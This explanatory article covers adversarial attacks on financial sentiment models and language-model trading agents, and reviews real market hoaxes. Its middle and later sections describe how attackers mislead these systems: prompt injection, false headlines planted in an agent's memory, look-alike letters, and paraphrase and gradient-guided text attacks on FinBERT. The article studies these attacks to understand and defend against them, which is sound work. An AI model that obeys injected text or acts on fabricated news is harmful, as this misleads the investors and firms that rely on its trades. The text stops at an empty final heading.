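# Adversarial robustness of financial language models and the safety of automated trading on text

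## How does a trading system turn text into orders?

A text-driven trading system is software that turns text such as news reports, company filings and social media posts into orders to buy, sell or hold shares and other assets. People have always traded on news, but software does it faster and on a larger scale, and often places the order before anyone has checked the text.

Adversarial robustness is how well a model keeps giving the right output when someone alters its input to mislead it. Trading is an unusual setting for this problem because much of the input is public. An attacker may be able to mislead a trading firm's software by altering a text it will collect, without breaking into the firm. Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, searched more than 25,000 security and machine-learning papers and found no earlier test of such attacks on a complete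 trading system that uses a language model to process news.

### From headline to order

Trading firms keep their systems secret, but Rizvani and colleagues have published the design of one they built for their experiments, so it is a good one to follow step by step. They mention a 2024 Reuters headline in their description, "Nvidia shares surge 13%, lift market value a record $330 billion".

The headline can reach the system through a news vendor or a scraper. A vendor such as Bloomberg or Refinitiv collects items from many publishers and sells them as a feed. A scraper is a program, run by the trader, that downloads web pages and extracts their text. It collects a page's underlying code, which can contain words that a browser never displays.

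Next, the software must decide which company the headline concerns. A Refinitiv search for Microsoft also returns the Nvidia headline, because the article mentions Microsoft. If a system assigned the headline to Microsoft, it would record good news for a stock that had just fallen by 1%. The ten language models that Rizvani and colleagues tested matched between 89% and 97% of unaltered headlines to the right company, so some errors occur at this step even without an attacker.

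A sentiment model then scores the text from −1 (bad news for the company) to +1 (good news). The system averages the day's scores for Nvidia, and then averages those daily figures over the last seven days. One day's news therefore makes up a seventh of the final sentiment figure.

Meanwhile a second model, a neural network for data that come in sequence, takes the last 50 days of prices and trading volumes and forecasts tomorrow's price. The system combines the two:

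combined signal = *w*₁ × forecast price change + *w*₂ × seven-day sentiment, where *w*₁ + *w*₂ = 1

The designers choose the weights by testing on past data. The weights matter a lot because the two inputs have different scales. A forecast rise of 1% enters the sum as 0.01, while a week of fairly good news might enter as 0.4. With equal weights, the news would count 40 times as much as the price forecast.

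Finally, the system decides what position to take, meaning how much of an asset to hold or owe. If the combined signal is above a set threshold, the system goes long, which means it buys shares and gains if the price rises. If the signal is below the negative of that threshold, the system goes short, which means it borrows shares, sells them, and gains if it can buy them back at a lower price. Between the two thresholds, it holds cash. Each position takes a fixed fraction of the system's capital, and the order executes when the market opens the next morning. Other systems can trade far more often than once a day.

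The order goes through a broker to an exchange, which matches it with an order in the opposite direction. That opposite order may come from a market maker, a firm that continuously offers both to buy and to sell and earns the small gap between its two prices. How easily an order goes through depends on liquidity, meaning how much people can trade quickly without moving the price. Nvidia's shares are very liquid, so a small fund's order barely moves their price. The same order in a tiny company's shares could move the price noticeably, which is called price impact.

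Rizvani and colleagues ran a backtest, which replays a trading strategy on past prices without sending real orders. They measured the strategy's return, the gain or loss as a percentage of the money invested. Their backtest deducts a fee per share and a fixed allowance for orders that execute at a worse price than expected. A backtest cannot show how the market would have reacted to the orders, which limits what it can establish about harm beyond one firm.

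### Word counts, sentiment models and trading agents

The oldest way to score a text is to count words. A program has one list of favorable words and another of unfavorable ones, and compares how often words from each list appear. News vendors supported this work with machine-readable feeds, which label each item by company, topic and time. Word counting is fast, and a person can check every step, but it misses context. "Losses narrowed" is good news, but a simple program marks it as bad because it contains the word "losses".

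Fine-tuned sentiment models handle such phrases better. Fine-tuning takes a model that has already learned general patterns of language and trains it further for a particular task. FinBERT, which first appeared in 2019, was trained on financial text and then on sentences that people had labeled as positive, negative or neutral. FinGPT, an open-source project from 2023, adapts larger language models like those behind chatbots. In this type of system, the model still produces only a score, and ordinary code with fixed rules turns that score into orders, as in the Nvidia example.

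A trading agent is a language model that reads market data and text and chooses trades itself. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent takes in market information, consults a memory of earlier events, reasons about what to do, issues an order, and stores the outcome. Some designs divide the work among several language models in the roles of analyst, researcher, manager and trader. Xia and colleagues count 80 studies, up to September 2026, that test the results of letting a system choose trades. Only 47 explicitly report transaction costs, which is a reason to discount the profits reported in this literature.

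*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that older trading algorithms follow logic someone has written down, and that an approved version does the same thing every time it receives the same input. Neither is true of an agent, so a firm can't check it in the same way. An agent's memory adds a further difficulty, which the paper illustrates with an invented case. An agent reads an altered headline about an upgrade for Nvidia on day 1 and stores the conclusion that Nvidia's outlook is positive. It buys 2,000 shares on day 3 and another 1,000 on day 5. In the simpler system above, a false headline drops out of the average after a week, whereas a false conclusion can stay in an agent's memory indefinitely unless the designer makes it expire.

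### Does text predict prices?

The case for trading on text rests on evidence that it contains information not yet reflected in prices, or that it influences other investors. *Giving Content to Investor Sentiment* (Paul Tetlock, 2007) used word counts from a daily *Wall Street Journal* column and found that unusually pessimistic columns preceded falls in share prices that later reversed. *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (Alejandro Lopez-Lira and Yuehua Tang, 2023) found that ChatGPT's judgments of whether headlines were good or bad for a company helped predict the next day's returns.

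A backtest can overstate a language model's predictive skill because the model's training data may already contain the outcomes being predicted. For example, a model trained on text up to 2023 may have seen what followed a headline from 2021. This problem, called look-ahead bias, does not arise with word counts. One way to measure it is to train a separate model for each year, using only text that existed by then. Ren and colleagues report results for one such family of models, ChronoGPT-Instruct, using the Sharpe ratio, which is a strategy's return above a risk-free rate divided by how much that return fluctuates. A strategy based on the time-limited models had a ratio of 0.95, while two models without the time limit reached 1.53 and 1.76. On those numbers, at least 54% to 62% of the apparent predictive power is genuine.

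The discount looks somewhat larger for trading agents. Ren and colleagues cite *Profit Mirage*, in which agents' Sharpe ratios fell by 51% to 62% when they were tested on periods after the models' training data ended. A change in the market could explain part of that fall. The bias also does not always make a model look better. When Glasserman and Lin removed company names from headlines, returns in their backtest improved, because GPT-3.5's general knowledge of the companies had distracted it more than knowledge of the future had helped.

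This objection applies less to the backtest by Rizvani and colleagues, because their version of FinBERT dates from 2023, before the test period. Their system returned 7.9% over 14 months from February 2024 with price forecasts alone and 19.22% with FinBERT's scores added, though the test covered only one period and ten large US companies. The evidence suggests that text has predictive power, perhaps half of what early backtests of language models implied. That is enough for firms to want text in their systems, and an altered text can change a system's trades more when the system gives text more weight.

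### Ways to mislead the system

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model make a mistake, although a person would read it the same way. An attacker might, for instance, replace a letter in "Nvidia" with a near-identical letter from another alphabet. The computer then receives a different string of characters, and the step that matches headlines to companies can fail.

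Fabricated news is an invented report that someone places where a trading system will treat it as evidence. It may also fool people. Prompt injection is text that tries to give a language model new instructions rather than false evidence. It can work because the model receives its owner's instructions and the outside text as one stream of words, with no reliable boundary between them. A sentiment model such as FinBERT takes no instructions, so prompt injection is mainly a problem for trading agents and for systems that use a general-purpose language model to score text.

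Papers use these terms differently. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey that sorts attacks on financial AI into 17 types, puts look-alike letters under prompt injection. But a swapped letter contains no instruction, and the remedies differ. Ordinary code can convert many look-alike letters back, but this conversion can't catch a false report in plain English. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) instead sorts attacks by target, separating manipulation of the information an agent relies on from attacks on the agent's own prompts, tools or memory.

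Any claim about such attacks depends on a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, can change and wants. In the study by Rizvani and colleagues, the attacker wants to lower a trading system's returns and knows that the system uses headlines and trades a particular stock. The attacker can alter headlines about that stock on a single day, but cannot change prices or the models. To profit from the attack, someone would also need to take a position in advance, and the misled systems would have to trade enough to move the price.

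The attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that succeed, also depends on whether success means changing the model's output or changing the order. If 100 altered headlines flip 90 sentiment scores but change only 20 orders, the rate is 90% by the first definition and 20% by the second.

### Who can alter what

A person who posts on social media can invent a claim but cannot change anyone else's report. The post affects only trading systems that collect social media posts or news from outlets that repeat the claim.

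A rogue editor has more power, because he or she can alter a genuine headline at its source in ways that readers cannot see, and the change reaches every system that takes the outlet's news. An intruder who breaks into a publisher gains much the same power, as happened in 2013 when hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to post a false report. An intruder could also intercept news on its way from the publisher to a single trading firm and change only what that firm receives. Rizvani and colleagues think tampering inside a news vendor is very unlikely, though a vendor may pass on a text that someone altered earlier.

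The issuer, the company whose shares are being traded, can manipulate the text a trading system reads without breaking into anything, because it writes its own press releases and filings. Rizvani and colleagues quote an earlier suggestion by Boucher and co-authors that a dishonest company could disguise bad news in its filings so that analysts' search tools fail to find it.

### Who uses these systems

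The clearest figures come from brokers that serve individual investors. Robinhood, a US broker, began letting customers connect their own AI agents in May 2026. By September 29, according to Robinhood (2026), more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for agent trading, and agents were using the company's tools almost 30 million times a day. That is about 200 uses per account per day, though a use may be only a request for data, not a trade.

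On the same day, Robinhood announced agents inside its own app that need no technical setup. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reported that customers could choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models. Each agent can spend only the money in a dedicated account, and customers must approve every trade unless they switch that setting off. Robinhood also listed an $8-a-month service that tracks emerging stories in social media chatter about thousands of US stocks. Through such a service, strangers' online posts can influence an agent's decisions.

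Agent accounts still hold little money. 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese transcript of the company's October 27 earnings call, puts customers' assets in these accounts at more than $250 million, about 0.06% of the almost $400 billion on the whole platform. If the number of accounts had not grown since September, the average account would hold roughly $1,700.

Other brokers differ in how much they let a connected AI do. In June 2026 Interactive Brokers let clients connect ChatGPT and Grok to their accounts, in addition to Claude, but clients had to review and confirm every order before it went to the market (Interactive Brokers, 2026). Four months later the company launched a service that lets eligible clients authorize a connected AI to monitor more than 75,000 stocks, options and funds and submit trades that meet the client's criteria (Interactive Brokers, 2026). Bulusu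 (2026), in *Interactive Brokers rolls outs natural language AI trading interface*, confirmed that these orders need no individual approval. Charles Schwab has been more cautious. EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* (2026) describes a limited trial in which traders can connect one AI model, which cannot move client funds.

Much less is known about hedge funds, banks and asset managers. In September 2025, Rizvani and colleagues invited 83 people in financial technology to answer a questionnaire, and 27 (32%) did. Twelve worked in asset management and eight at hedge funds. About seven in ten said that using AI for sentiment analysis or news-driven trading was at least somewhat common in their industry, but this reflects their impressions of what other firms do. Nine of the 27 said they themselves used or planned to use AI to score news sentiment.

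The group was also a convenience sample. The researchers approached people they could find, partly through LinkedIn, and those interested in AI may have been more likely to reply. Even if the 27 respondents had been chosen at random, the true share for sentiment scoring could be anywhere from about 19% to 52%. The survey shows that some professionals use language models in this way or intend to, but it cannot show how many.

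Wang and Saxena note that the most popular academic design for a trading agent has more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, a site for sharing code. A star is more like a bookmark than an installation, so the count is weak evidence of professional use. Firms do not publish how much money they trade on text-based signals, whether a language model only scores the news or also picks the trade, or how often a person approves the order. Their defenses are equally unclear. Sixteen of the 27 respondents said that data providers prepare the news for trading models, but Rizvani and colleagues could not establish whether those providers or their customers remove hidden text and look-alike letters.

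## Has false or misread text moved real markets?

False text has moved share prices many times, and in two well-documented cases a company lost more than half its market value within minutes. Some cases began as fraud and others as honest mistakes. The role of trading software is much harder to establish, because firms rarely disclose which orders a program placed or why. The clearest evidence that software that reads news can move prices on its own comes from a study of errors in a commercial news feed, and those movements were small.

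### Hoaxes and hijacked accounts

On August 24, 2000, Mark Jakob emailed a false press release about Emulex, a California technology company, to Internet Wire, a press release distributor that had recently employed him. The release claimed that Emulex's chief executive had resigned, that the company was lowering its reported earnings, and that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, was investigating. Several news organizations republished it the next day. According to the SEC's *Defendant in Emulex Hoax Sentenced* (2001), the share price then fell 59% in 16 minutes, from $103.94 to $43.00, before the Nasdaq exchange halted trading. Trading resumed later that day, after the hoax came to light, and the shares closed at $105.75.

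The recovery did not help people who had already sold, and the SEC (2000) put investors' trading losses in the millions of dollars. Jakob received 44 months in prison. Nothing in the SEC's account suggests that news-reading programs took part, but the same text can mislead software. All three language models that Wang and Saxena tested on the release sold their entire position.

On April 23, 2013, a false tweet from the hijacked Associated Press (AP) Twitter account affected the whole market. It said that there had been two explosions at the White House and that President Obama had been injured. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell from 14,697 to 14,554, or about 1%, according to MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013). The companies in the S&P 500, a broader index, briefly lost $136.5 billion in value.

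Reports differ on how long the fall and recovery took. Valetkevitch, in *Wall St cuts gains, then bounces back after bogus tweet*, wrote that the S&P 500 fell and recovered in about five seconds. That can't be right for the whole episode, because Gandel (2013), in *Tweet Retreat*, times the tweet at 1:07:50 pm and Quartz puts the market's low at 1:10 pm. The TRADE's *Don’t make a hash of it!* describes a return to the earlier level four minutes later. The fall therefore lasted about two minutes and the recovery a few minutes at most, and the five seconds may describe only the steepest part. The Associated Press (2013) issued its denial at 1:12 pm, after prices had begun to recover, so some buyers must have doubted the tweet or heard from another source that it was false.

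In May 2023, a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon, probably made with AI, spread on Twitter, partly through an account posing as a Bloomberg news feed. The S&P 500 fell about 0.3% and recovered within minutes, as local officials denied the report.

In January 2024, someone took over the SEC's X account and falsely announced that the agency had approved exchange-traded funds that hold bitcoin. Bitcoin rose by more than $1,000, or roughly 2%, then fell by more than $2,000 after the SEC disowned the post. The SEC did approve the funds the next day. A trading system that checked only whether the claim was plausible would have accepted it.

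### Did people or programs sell first?

Eric Hunsader, who ran the market research firm Nanex, thought people started the selling in 2013 and price-following programs then joined in. He told Gandel that the first high-speed trading firms reacted 15 seconds after the tweet, whereas most trading algorithms respond to new data within milliseconds. Most of these algorithms also respond only to particular events, such as the monthly jobs figures.

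The Wall Street Journal (2013) presented the opposite theory, that a keyword-searching program started the selling, though regulators had not identified the firm behind it. The article suggested that technology might now let a small trading firm cause a market move that once required a large hedge fund.

The 15-second delay is consistent with either a person or a program reacting to the tweet. A person can read a one-line tweet and press a button in that time, and a simple program that checks Twitter every few seconds could be just as slow.

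Programs can also deepen a fall without selling anything. Dennis Dick, a trader whom Valetkevitch quoted, said that high-frequency traders cancel their orders whenever this kind of news appears. With fewer buyers waiting, each sale pushes the price down further. A sharp dip could therefore come from people selling, programs selling, or programs cancelling orders. *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash* points out that the speed of the event and the secrecy of the algorithms make causal claims difficult. To identify the cause, an investigator would need records that link each order to a firm and to whatever prompted it.

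It is also unclear who gained. In *Meltdown Moments*, Bart Chilton (2013), then a commissioner at the US futures regulator, wrote that high-frequency traders had probably made money both as prices fell and as they rose, but he offered no data.

### Old news and an untraced headline

The largest fall in any of these cases began by accident, and *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock* (Carvalho, Klagge and Moench, 2009) reconstructs it almost minute by minute. In September 2008, a 2002 article about the bankruptcy of United Airlines' parent company appeared among the most-viewed business stories on a Florida newspaper's website, apparently without a date. Google's news-indexing program added it to search results. The next morning, September 8, an employee of a financial information company found the article while searching for recent bankruptcies and sent a summary to Bloomberg's service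 for professional investors at about 10:53 am.

United's shares began to fall sharply at 10:57 and reached $3.00 at 11:00, 76% below the previous close of $12.30. By the time Nasdaq halted trading at 11:07, they had climbed back to about $8. Bloomberg reported United's denial at 11:16, and trading resumed at 12:30 pm with the price near $11.25.

A machine and a person both contributed to this error. Schaper reported that the research firm insisted Google had dated the story September 8, 2008, while a spokesman for the *Chicago Tribune*, which first published it, said the content was clearly about 2002. The article gave United's share price as 97 cents, when the shares were trading at around $12. A person or program that compared the two prices could have caught the mistake.

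The trading pattern is only weak evidence of who sold. Carvalho and colleagues cite Lei and Li, who found that trades became more frequent but not larger, and that traders used orders designed to execute on several exchanges at once. Programs often trade this way, but so do people using ordinary order-routing software.

United's shares recovered only partly that day, closing 11.2% down although the correction had been public for hours. To estimate how much of this fall came from the false story, Carvalho and colleagues modeled United's returns using the S&P 500, the price of oil and an index of airline shares, then compared the actual share price with the model's prediction. After three trading sessions the shares were still more than two standard deviations below the prediction, and they returned to the predicted level only on the seventh day.

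Shares in four other US airlines also fell, though the article was not about them. They were down between 26% and 32% at their lowest points and closed down between 2.5% and 5.3%. At the close, the five airlines together were still worth over $500 million less than the day before.

Carvalho and colleagues could not explain the slow recovery. They found no evidence that United's shares had become harder to trade or that investors had come to distrust information about the company. Adding a measure of the health of US banks to their model did not change the result. But the model explained only about 40% of the variation in United's returns, and this is a single case from a very unusual month, a week before the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed.

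The false tariff headline of April 7, 2025 is harder to classify because no one could trace its source. It claimed that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause on new tariffs. The S&P 500, which had opened down 4.7%, swung to a gain of 3.4%. According to Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash*, the index gained $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18 am, lost $2.5 trillion by 10:41 after a White House denial, and ended the day down 0.2%.

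Much of the attention went to Walter Bloomberg, an anonymous X account with nearly a million followers and no connection to Bloomberg News. It had posted the headline by 10:13, some minutes after prices began to rise. NBC News reported that the television channel CNBC mentioned the headline at about 10:14 while trying to explain the rise, although one anchor noted that its source was unclear. The rise therefore helped spread the claim that seemed to explain it. A trading system could make the same mistake if it treats a price rise as confirmation of a story.

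The headline may have come from a misunderstanding. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, had been asked on Fox News that morning about a pause but had not said one was coming. Two days later Trump did announce a 90-day pause, and the S&P 500 rose 9.5%.

### Rumors written with AI

Language models have made false reports easier to produce. On August 3, 2026, the securities regulator in Sichuan, China, announced a penalty against an investor who had used AI tools to write false articles about a producer of soda ash, a chemical used to make glass. According to 金融界's *警惕AI金融“小作文”！“95后”投资者造谣套利遭重罚* (2026), the investor posted four similar articles on November 28, 2023, claiming that a boiler failure had stopped production and would take at least six months to repair. Two days later, the investor posted 13 more, claiming that an earthquake had damaged the factory.

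During the same period, the investor made 85,000 yuan (roughly $12,000) trading soda ash futures, which are contracts to buy or sell the chemical later at an agreed price. The regulator confiscated the profit and fined the investor 400,000 yuan.

It is doubtful that the articles moved the price. Together they had 8,794 reads by the day after publication, a small audience for a national futures market, though some investors asked the company whether the claims were true. The investor argued that the articles had no real effect on the market. The regulator rejected this defense, saying they had disrupted the normal flow of information, but the report of its decision gives no price change. The regulator also counted all the profit from trading in that period as illegal, so the 85,000 yuan does not measure how much profit the articles produced.

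Beijing's securities regulator penalized two people in May 2026 over articles from August 2025 that falsely claimed a listed company had received large additional chip orders. One argued in defense that AI had generated the content, but the defense failed. The fines totaled 450,000 yuan, and the illegal gains were less than 300 yuan. Both cases are better evidence of how easily people can now produce rumors than of how those rumors affect prices.

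### Paid promotion on investing websites

Famous incidents are a biased sample because people notice a false report when the price moves. Researchers can avoid some of this bias by starting from the false articles instead. In *Social Media and Financial News Manipulation*, Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner (2023) studied articles that the SEC exposed as paid promotion on websites where investors share stock analysis. Rick Pearson, an undercover whistleblower, had helped reveal the scheme. *Fake News*, an earlier version of the study, counts 171 such articles by 20 authors about 47 companies.

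The fraudulent articles raised share prices and trading by individual investors. After the SEC revealed the fraud in 2017, individual investors traded less on all news on these platforms, including honest articles. Trading volume fell by 23.5% for small companies. False text can therefore do harm even after it is exposed, by making people distrust true text.

But it is hard to say how much of the initial price rise came from false statements about the companies. Kiplinger's *Beware Fake Stock News* reports that the SEC alleged more than 250 articles falsely denied that the writer had been paid. Articles with such false denials can still contain some accurate good news. Promoters also chose which companies to praise and when, and a company that pays for favorable articles may publish its own good news in the same week. The results concern individual investors and do not show whether any trading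 software responded to the articles.

*Fake News, Investor Attention, and Market Reaction*, which used the same SEC case, found that fake articles drew significantly more attention than a comparison group of legitimate ones. It found no evidence that commenters could tell the two apart, and editors at Seeking Alpha, one of the websites, were only modestly better.

Researchers who studied 125,475 articles from sites of this kind found that fake articles were more common in the days before a company's quarterly results, when uncertainty is high (University of Colorado, 2025). The fakes lose their influence once the real figures are out.

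### When software misreads a true article

A program can also react wrongly to a true article. *First to "Read" the News* (von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa, 2015) isolates the effect of such errors on prices. The paper studies RavenPack, whose software scores articles from the Dow Jones Newswire and sends the results to subscribers, including hedge funds, in about 0.3 seconds. Subscribers receive a sentiment score and a relevance score for each company in an article. The relevance score runs from 0 to 100, and RavenPack recommends using only articles that score at least 90. A bank that only advised on a takeover would typically score about 20.

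Researchers normally can't separate the effect of a score from the effect of the news itself, because the two arrive together. RavenPack's software updates made it possible to separate them. The company released new versions in 2011 and 2012 and ran each on articles going back to 2004. Von Beschwitz and colleagues treated the newest version as correct and looked for articles that an older version had scored differently. If the old software had marked an article as highly relevant to a company and the new software did not, subscribers had received a false alarm.

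In the first five seconds after these false alarms, too short a time for a person to read an article and trade on it, prices followed RavenPack's sentiment score more closely than they had after similar articles before the service started in April 2009. The movement began to reverse after about 30 seconds, and most of it was gone within two minutes, as one would expect if programs traded first and people then corrected them. The evidence for the reversal is weaker than for the initial movement. Its estimated size is about what one would expect, but it is not statistically significant, which the researchers attribute to the small number of false alarms.

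They had more data on the opposite error, in which the old software had overlooked a relevant article. They compared these overlooked articles with relevant ones that RavenPack had flagged correctly, and measured how early the price reacted:

speed = |return in first 5 seconds| ÷ (|return in first 5 seconds| + |return from second 6 to second 120|)

The vertical bars mean that the price change is measured by its size, regardless of direction. The sample contained 321,912 article-company pairs from April 2009 to September 2012. Speed was 1.3 percentage points higher for articles RavenPack had flagged, about a tenth of the average. The two groups did not differ significantly before the service started, so the gap probably came from RavenPack's scores rather than the articles themselves.

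Flagged articles also made shares harder to trade for a few seconds. One likely reason is that market makers offer worse prices when they fear the other trader has already processed the news.

Traders seem to have learned how much to trust the scores. The scores affected prices more in industries where they had recently been accurate, and a one-standard-deviation increase in past accuracy almost doubled the effect in the first five seconds. This is sensible, but it means an error is likely to do more damage in a feed with a good record.

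In the published version of their study, von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa (2020) describe the price distortions as small and quickly corrected. They also found that the software was particularly good at discounting the positive spin in press releases, so machine reading is sometimes better than a hasty human reading. In the 2015 version, they suggest that the total effect of machine reading is probably much larger than RavenPack's share, since other companies sell similar scores and some trading firms produce their own. But the data end in 2012, long before firms could use today's language models, and the errors were accidental, whereas an attacker could choose which company to target and when.

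None of the incidents in this section relied on an adversarial example, meaning text altered specifically to fool a model. The hoaxes were in plain sight and could fool people as well as programs. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), a study of attacks on trading agents, still opens with the AP tweet from 2013. The evidence on adversarial text comes from experiments, but attempts in real markets may have gone unreported. If a hidden change to a headline misled a single firm, the only trace might be a few bad trades, and the firm would have little reason to publicize them.

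## Can rewording a sentence change how a sentiment model scores it?

Rewording can change the score, and with older sentiment models it often does. In one study, researchers found paraphrases that changed FinBERT's label for 30% to 54% of sentences, depending on the dataset. FinBERT also makes the opposite mistake, keeping its label when an edit reverses a sentence's meaning. It is much less certain how often either error would lead to a bad trade. These wording changes are all visible to a reader, unlike the edits that Rizvani and colleagues tested.

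### Rewording as a search problem

An attacker who rewords a text needs the model's output to change while a person still reads the text the same way. Researchers write this as an optimization problem:

choose *x*′ to maximize *L*(*f*(*x*′), *y*)

subject to edits(*x*, *x*′) ≤ *b* and distance(*x*, *x*′) ≤ *η*

Here *x* is the original text, *x*′ the altered text, *f* the model and *y* the right answer. The loss, *L*, is a number that grows as the model's output gets further from *y*. The limit *b* caps the number of edits, for example at one word, and *η* caps how much the meaning may change.

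It is hard to measure whether a reworded text keeps its meaning. Most studies compare embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent texts, and treat two texts as similar in meaning if their embeddings are close. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, point out that a rewording attack exploits a difference between two models. A reference model places the original and reworded texts close together, while the target model places them far enough apart to give them different labels.

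The effect of an attack also depends on whether the attacker alters an existing text or adds a new one. If the attacker alters a text, the model never receives the original wording. Adding a text is easier because it takes only a social media account, but the original and everything else written about the company that day dilute its effect.

### One word in one added tweet

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars*, were the first to test such attacks in finance. They attacked three models that use tweets and past prices to predict whether a share will rise or fall the next day. Their data contained 10,824 instances covering 88 stocks from 2014 to 2016, and they kept 1,408 of those instances for testing. The simulated attacker copied a genuine tweet, replaced one word with a near-synonym, and posted the result as a quote tweet, leaving the original in place.

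The researchers used two search methods to choose the tweet, the word and the replacement. The attack success rate, the share of correct predictions that became wrong, ranged from 11.8% to 19.7%, compared with 4.5% to 11.9% for random changes. The advantage over random changes differed between models. On Stocknet, the better method reached 16.8%, compared with 4.5% for random changes. On FinLSTM, random changes alone reached 11.9%, so part of that model's weakness is general instability. When the attacker deleted a word instead of replacing it, the search methods did no better against FinLSTM than random deletion.

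Changing more words or more tweets made the attack only slightly more effective. The attack worked much better when the altered tweet replaced the original, which confirms that adding text is harder than replacing it.

Xie and colleagues also simulated a strategy that bought every stock Stocknet predicted would rise and sold it a day later. After about two years, a portfolio that started with $10,000 was worth $3,200 less with the attack than without it.

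That figure calls for some caution because the researchers measured success only on predictions that turned out to be correct. A real attacker can't know which predictions are correct until the next day's prices arrive, so would also turn some wrong predictions into right ones. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, which Xie and colleagues describe as about the best available, and an attack flips 15% of all its predictions. Then 9% of predictions go from right to wrong and 6% go from wrong to right, so accuracy falls only from 60% to 57%. If the simulated attacker also left wrong predictions alone, the $3,200 overstates the loss.

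### Paraphrasing the whole sentence

An attacker who can rephrase a whole sentence has far more options than one who can only change individual words. Leippold (2023), in *Sentiment Spin*, used GPT-3 to reword negative financial sentences and fooled word-counting methods close to 99% of the time. Models such as BERT, the general language model that FinBERT was built from, withstood that attack.

A better attack soon changed the picture. Leippold and Turetken (2024), in *Battle of Transformers*, used GPT-4o to paraphrase sentences from three public datasets and tested the results on FinBERT and FinGPT. Johnsen, in *How to Break a Financial Sentiment Model Without Changing What It Means*, describes the method while reviewing the version published in 2026. GPT-4o writes 25 paraphrases of each sentence, and the researchers rank them by a ratio:

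score = similarity according to GPT-4o ÷ similarity according to the target model

A high score means GPT-4o's embedding barely changes while the target's changes a lot. GPT-4o then checks that the paraphrase keeps the original sentiment, and the researchers try the three best candidates on the target.

The attack changed 30% of FinBERT's labels and 22% of FinGPT's on the Financial PhraseBank, a set of human-labeled sentences from financial news. It changed 54% of FinBERT's labels on financial tweets and 50% on SEntFiN, a collection of news with sentiment labeled for each company. FinGPT's rates on those two datasets were in the low 40% range.

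The PhraseBank result is in some ways more worrying, because both models had trained on that dataset. FinBERT's accuracy fell from 97.2% to 71.0% and FinGPT's from 99.2% to 78.5%, so part of the original accuracy must have depended on familiar phrasing.

Johnsen's review also describes how FinBERT relies heavily on words such as "rose" and "fell", so it may wrongly label a sentence neutral if the sentence gives this year's and last year's profit without such a word. It tends to treat "fell" as bad news even when a loss fell. The word "fall" can also mislead it in a neutral forecast that sales will fall within some range.

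When Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari reran the attack on FinBERT, they got a similar result. They used 185 PhraseBank sentences that FinBERT had labeled correctly and on which all the human annotators agreed. The success rate depended partly on how many paraphrases they tried. At least one paraphrase changed the label for 11% of sentences when they tried four per sentence, about 31% when they tried 25, and 39% when they tried every usable paraphrase, up to 40 per sentence.

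Leippold and Turetken call this a white-box attack, meaning that the attacker has access to the target model's internals, in this case its embeddings. Johnsen calls it black-box because it does not use the model's gradients, which show how small changes to the input would affect the output. Anyone can download FinBERT and obtain its embeddings, but those of a trading firm's private model would be harder to obtain.

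### Adding fluent text

*Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher success rates for ChameleonAttack, which adds text after the original wording without changing it.

A computer can't change a word by a small amount and see whether the attack improves, so the method starts with mixtures, such as 60% of one word and 40% of another. It uses the target model's gradients to adjust the proportions until the model makes the desired error, then narrows each mixture step by step to a single word. The result is usually gibberish, so a second language model turns it into a fluent passage.

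The headline success rate of 93.4% is the attack's best result against FinBERT, achieved on positive tweets, though the other results for FinBERT were all above 91%. TextFooler, an older method that swaps synonyms, succeeded only 6% to 9% of the time. When Liu and colleagues replaced the gradient search with a random one, success fell to 12.3%, so most of the attack's effectiveness depends on access to the model's internals.

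An added passage can also contain new information. If a report of rising profits gains a sentence about trouble ahead, a lower score may be correct. Liu and colleagues tried to rule this out by measuring how similar the altered texts were to the originals, and the similarity averaged 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. But a long text's embedding can stay similar after one discouraging sentence is added, so a high average is weak evidence that the correct label stayed the same.

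### When the meaning changes and the label does not

Cioboata and Bildea (2026), in *Evaluating Semantic Insensitivity in Financial Sentiment Analysis*, tested FinBERT in the opposite way. They replaced the key financial term in a sentence with one that had the opposite implication, such as "profit" with "loss" or "revenue" with "cost", and kept the company, the numbers and the other wording. A model that responds to a sentence's meaning should usually give the new version a different label.

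FinBERT kept the same label after rewording for 288 of 317 sentences, or 90.85%. One rewording changed a rise in operating profit to a rise in operating cost, and FinBERT still labeled the sentence positive. Another changed a fall in earnings to a fall in losses, and the label stayed negative. FinBERT kept its label for 94% of the sentences it had originally labeled negative and just under 90% of those it had labeled positive, although the paper's discussion describes positive sentences as the more vulnerable.

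These results fit well with the paraphrase attack. If FinBERT gives too much weight to "fell" and too little to what fell, it will score a company whose losses fell too low, and its score won't respond when someone changes "earnings fell" to "losses fell". Cioboata and Bildea suggest that the model's attention mechanism, which determines how much each word influences the others, concentrates on verbs and numbers. They leave measuring those attention weights to future work, so this explanation is still a hypothesis.

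The 90.85% figure probably overestimates how often FinBERT misses a reversal. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, selected and edited the sentences, and some edits may not have reversed the meaning. Higher costs, for instance, are not always bad news for a growing company. The researchers also kept sentences that FinBERT had labeled wrongly before the edit. If FinBERT had labeled a profitable quarter negative and kept that label after "profit" became "loss", the label would now be correct, but the study would still count it as an error.

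The study also compared labels, not scores. FinBERT might have gone from 95% to 55% confident that a sentence was positive without changing its label. That would be a sizable change for a trading system that averages scores, as many do.

### What the success rates measure

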